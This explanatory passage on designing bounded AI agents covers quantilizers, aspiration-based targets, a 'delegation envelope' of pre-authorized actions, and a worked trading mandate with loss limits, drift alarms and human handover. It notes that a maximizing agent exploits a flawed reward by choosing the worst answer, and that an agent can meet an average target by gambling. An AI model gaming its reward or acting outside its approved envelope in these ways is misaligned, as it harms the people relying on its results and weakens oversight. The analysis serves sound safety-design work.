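Some designers avoid maximizing because an agent that maximizes a flawed score tends to exploit its errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. A model normally gives the first two answers 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, but a maximizer always picks the third, which is the worst.

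A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, instead ranks the actions in a baseline distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. In this example, it gives the following results.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of the worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the baseline | 2% | 0.74 |
| From the top 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
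| From the top 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Always the highest score | 100% | 0.40 |

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the baseline, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's. This protects people only if the baseline is safe. An agent that chose from the top half every day would have a 91% chance of picking the worst answer at least once in 60 days. A trading agent's natural baseline is what human traders have done, which may be dangerous in market conditions they never faced.

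Aspiration-based designs give the agent a target to meet instead of a score to maximize. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the target is a set of acceptable values for the agent's expected totals on several measures, which are never combined into one number. SatisfIA, a research project on such designs, describes an agent that uses its world model to work out which results each action would still allow, and discards or adjusts targets it can't reach. The agent then picks out actions that look safe on separate criteria, chooses among them at random, and updates its target after good or bad luck.

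An agent can still meet a target for its average result by gambling. A coin toss between gaining 30% and losing 20% has an expected return of 5%, so the separate safety criteria are essential. These include how much the agent changes its environment and how unusual its behavior is, and they might rule out the extravagant plans that a simple target of 99% confidence allowed. SatisfIA's researchers called their work exploratory and assumed, as a first step, that the agent already has a good enough fixed model of the world. A market agent would not have one, so if the market drifted, the agent could miss its target without detecting it.

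### A region where the agent may act without asking

These alternatives limit what an agent tries to achieve. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, focus on what it has permission to do. They describe four gaps that can remain when somebody gives an agent a task:

- The semantic gap is uncertainty about what the request means.
- The evidentiary gap is uncertainty about which sources the agent may rely on.
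- The procedural gap is uncertainty about the permitted method.
- The institutional gap is uncertainty about who has the authority to approve the action.

Each gap is one minus the probability that the corresponding part of the task is specified well enough, given what has happened so far. Closure here means that the conditions for a valid action are settled. This differs from informational closure, since an agent can have clear permission to buy a stock without being able to predict its price.

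Their example is a request to rebook a business trip after a meeting moves. The agent may use the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. It can place a hold on a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. It must get approval for an international trip or a larger increase. They call the set of pre-authorized actions a delegation envelope:

D = {a : the action passes the semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional checks}.

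The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and escalates the decision or does nothing outside it. When the checks involve judgment, the probability that all four hold must reach a minimum, which is higher for more serious actions. Actions that pass the checks separately may still not be allowed together. For example, a company might let an employee draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment.

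With the envelope, people state in advance what they want, whereas an agent with Brunnermeier's incomplete objective has to infer it. Someone still has to decide how often the agent should ask for approval. According to Brunnermeier, an agent that asks too rarely goes unchecked when it matters most, but if it asks too often, people learn to approve without looking. Armesto and Kolb suggest measuring both unauthorized actions and needless requests.

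The framework is a proposal. Armesto and Kolb, executives at a software company, report no new experiments or deployment results. Their main hypothesis is that when these gaps are large, closing them helps more than giving the agent extra time to think, and they outline a benchmark that could test this.

### A trading mandate

The instruction "understand the market completely and trade on it" can now become a mandate. Suppose the owner has $10 million and the agent's model covers 20 stocks, whose combined value typically moves by 0.5% on a calm day and 2% on a turbulent one, and grows by 0.03% a day on average.

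| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | Hold up to $4 million of the 20 named stocks and keep the rest in cash. Don't borrow. The mandate ends after 60 trading days, or earlier if the exchange changes its rules. |
| Question | Each evening, give a 90% interval for the next day's change in the value of the stocks held. |
| Goal | Aim for an expected gain of about $70,000 over the 60 days. If the holding has to shrink, the goal shrinks with it. |
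| Comparator | Report the result beside that of an equal split of the 20 stocks with the same share in cash. |
| Loss limit | Stop when the fund has lost $300,000. |
| Abstention | If the interval is wider than ±$100,000, buy nothing and sell a quarter of the stocks each day until it fits. If the agent can't give a finite interval, it hands over. |
| Drift alarm | Run the gambler's bet against the original model's intervals, with a threshold of $250. |
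| Handover | After a stop or an alarm, place no more orders. A named trader takes over within 30 minutes, with a list of all holdings and open orders. |
| Authority | Ask before any order above $200,000, before trading more than $1 million in a day, and before any action not listed here. |

On calm days the agent holds $4 million of stock, and its interval is about ±$33,000. The expected gain is $1,200 a day, or $72,000 over the mandate, so it has no reason to ask permission to invest more. When turbulence begins, the interval widens to about ±$132,000. The agent sells a quarter of its stock, which narrows the interval to ±$99,000, and then stops selling.

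The mandate is easier to check than complete understanding because the owner can count the misses, compare the result with the equal split and confirm from the records that the agent stayed within its limits. It also gives the agent little reason to make the market quieter, since a halt would earn it nothing. The agent's forecasts stay private, so they can't set off the kind of reaction that the Scientist AI's designers had to plan for, though its orders still can.

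The alarm has up to a 24% chance of sounding falsely during the mandate. If calm-day price moves tripled, it would take about ten days to sound, and the fund would have roughly a one in ten chance of hitting its loss limit before then. The fund could also lose more than the limit allows. A 7% fall on the first day would cost $280,000 and stay within the limit, but the same fall after a $200,000 loss would exceed it. The rule for selling in turbulence would also be dangerous if many large funds shared it, because they would all sell together, as they did in 2007.

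### An event the mandate doesn't name

Suppose a cyberattack closes the exchange for a week, and the stocks reopen 15% lower. The price feed keeps repeating Monday's closing price, so the agent records five days with no change. Each day's change falls inside the agent's interval and counts as a hit. The gambler loses money, which moves the alarm further from its threshold, and the agent's estimate of risk falls throughout the closure. The recorded loss is zero, so the loss limit isn't triggered. When trading resumes, the fund loses $600,000, twice its limit.

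The owner could prevent the false confidence by using the rule from the travel example and accepting only prices less than 15 minutes old. The agent would then hand over on the first morning, but the trader couldn't sell the stocks either, so the fund would probably lose about as much. The $4 million cap and the ban on borrowing limit the damage, and neither depends on a forecast. A fund that had borrowed enough to hold $40 million of the same stocks would have lost $6 million, or 60% of the owner's money.

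The mandate still works when this event happens, partly because it lists what the agent may do rather than what may happen, which nobody can list completely. The owner can make the list of actions complete by giving the agent access to nothing else.

Even that protection could miss a less dramatic event. For example, one of the 20 companies, a bank, could sell its business and use its stock market listing to become a mining company. The name would still be on the list, the prices would be fresh, and the order would be below $200,000, so every check would pass even though the owner never meant to invest in a mine. Like entropy, Armesto and Kolb's gaps don't reveal the problem if the agent estimates them itself, because an agent that hasn't thought of this possibility will see no gap.

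The drift alarm might go off if the new company's price moved very differently, but one stock in 20 may not change the total enough to trigger it. If the alarm doesn't go off, the error lasts until a person reviews the list, which the expiry date requires after 60 trading days.
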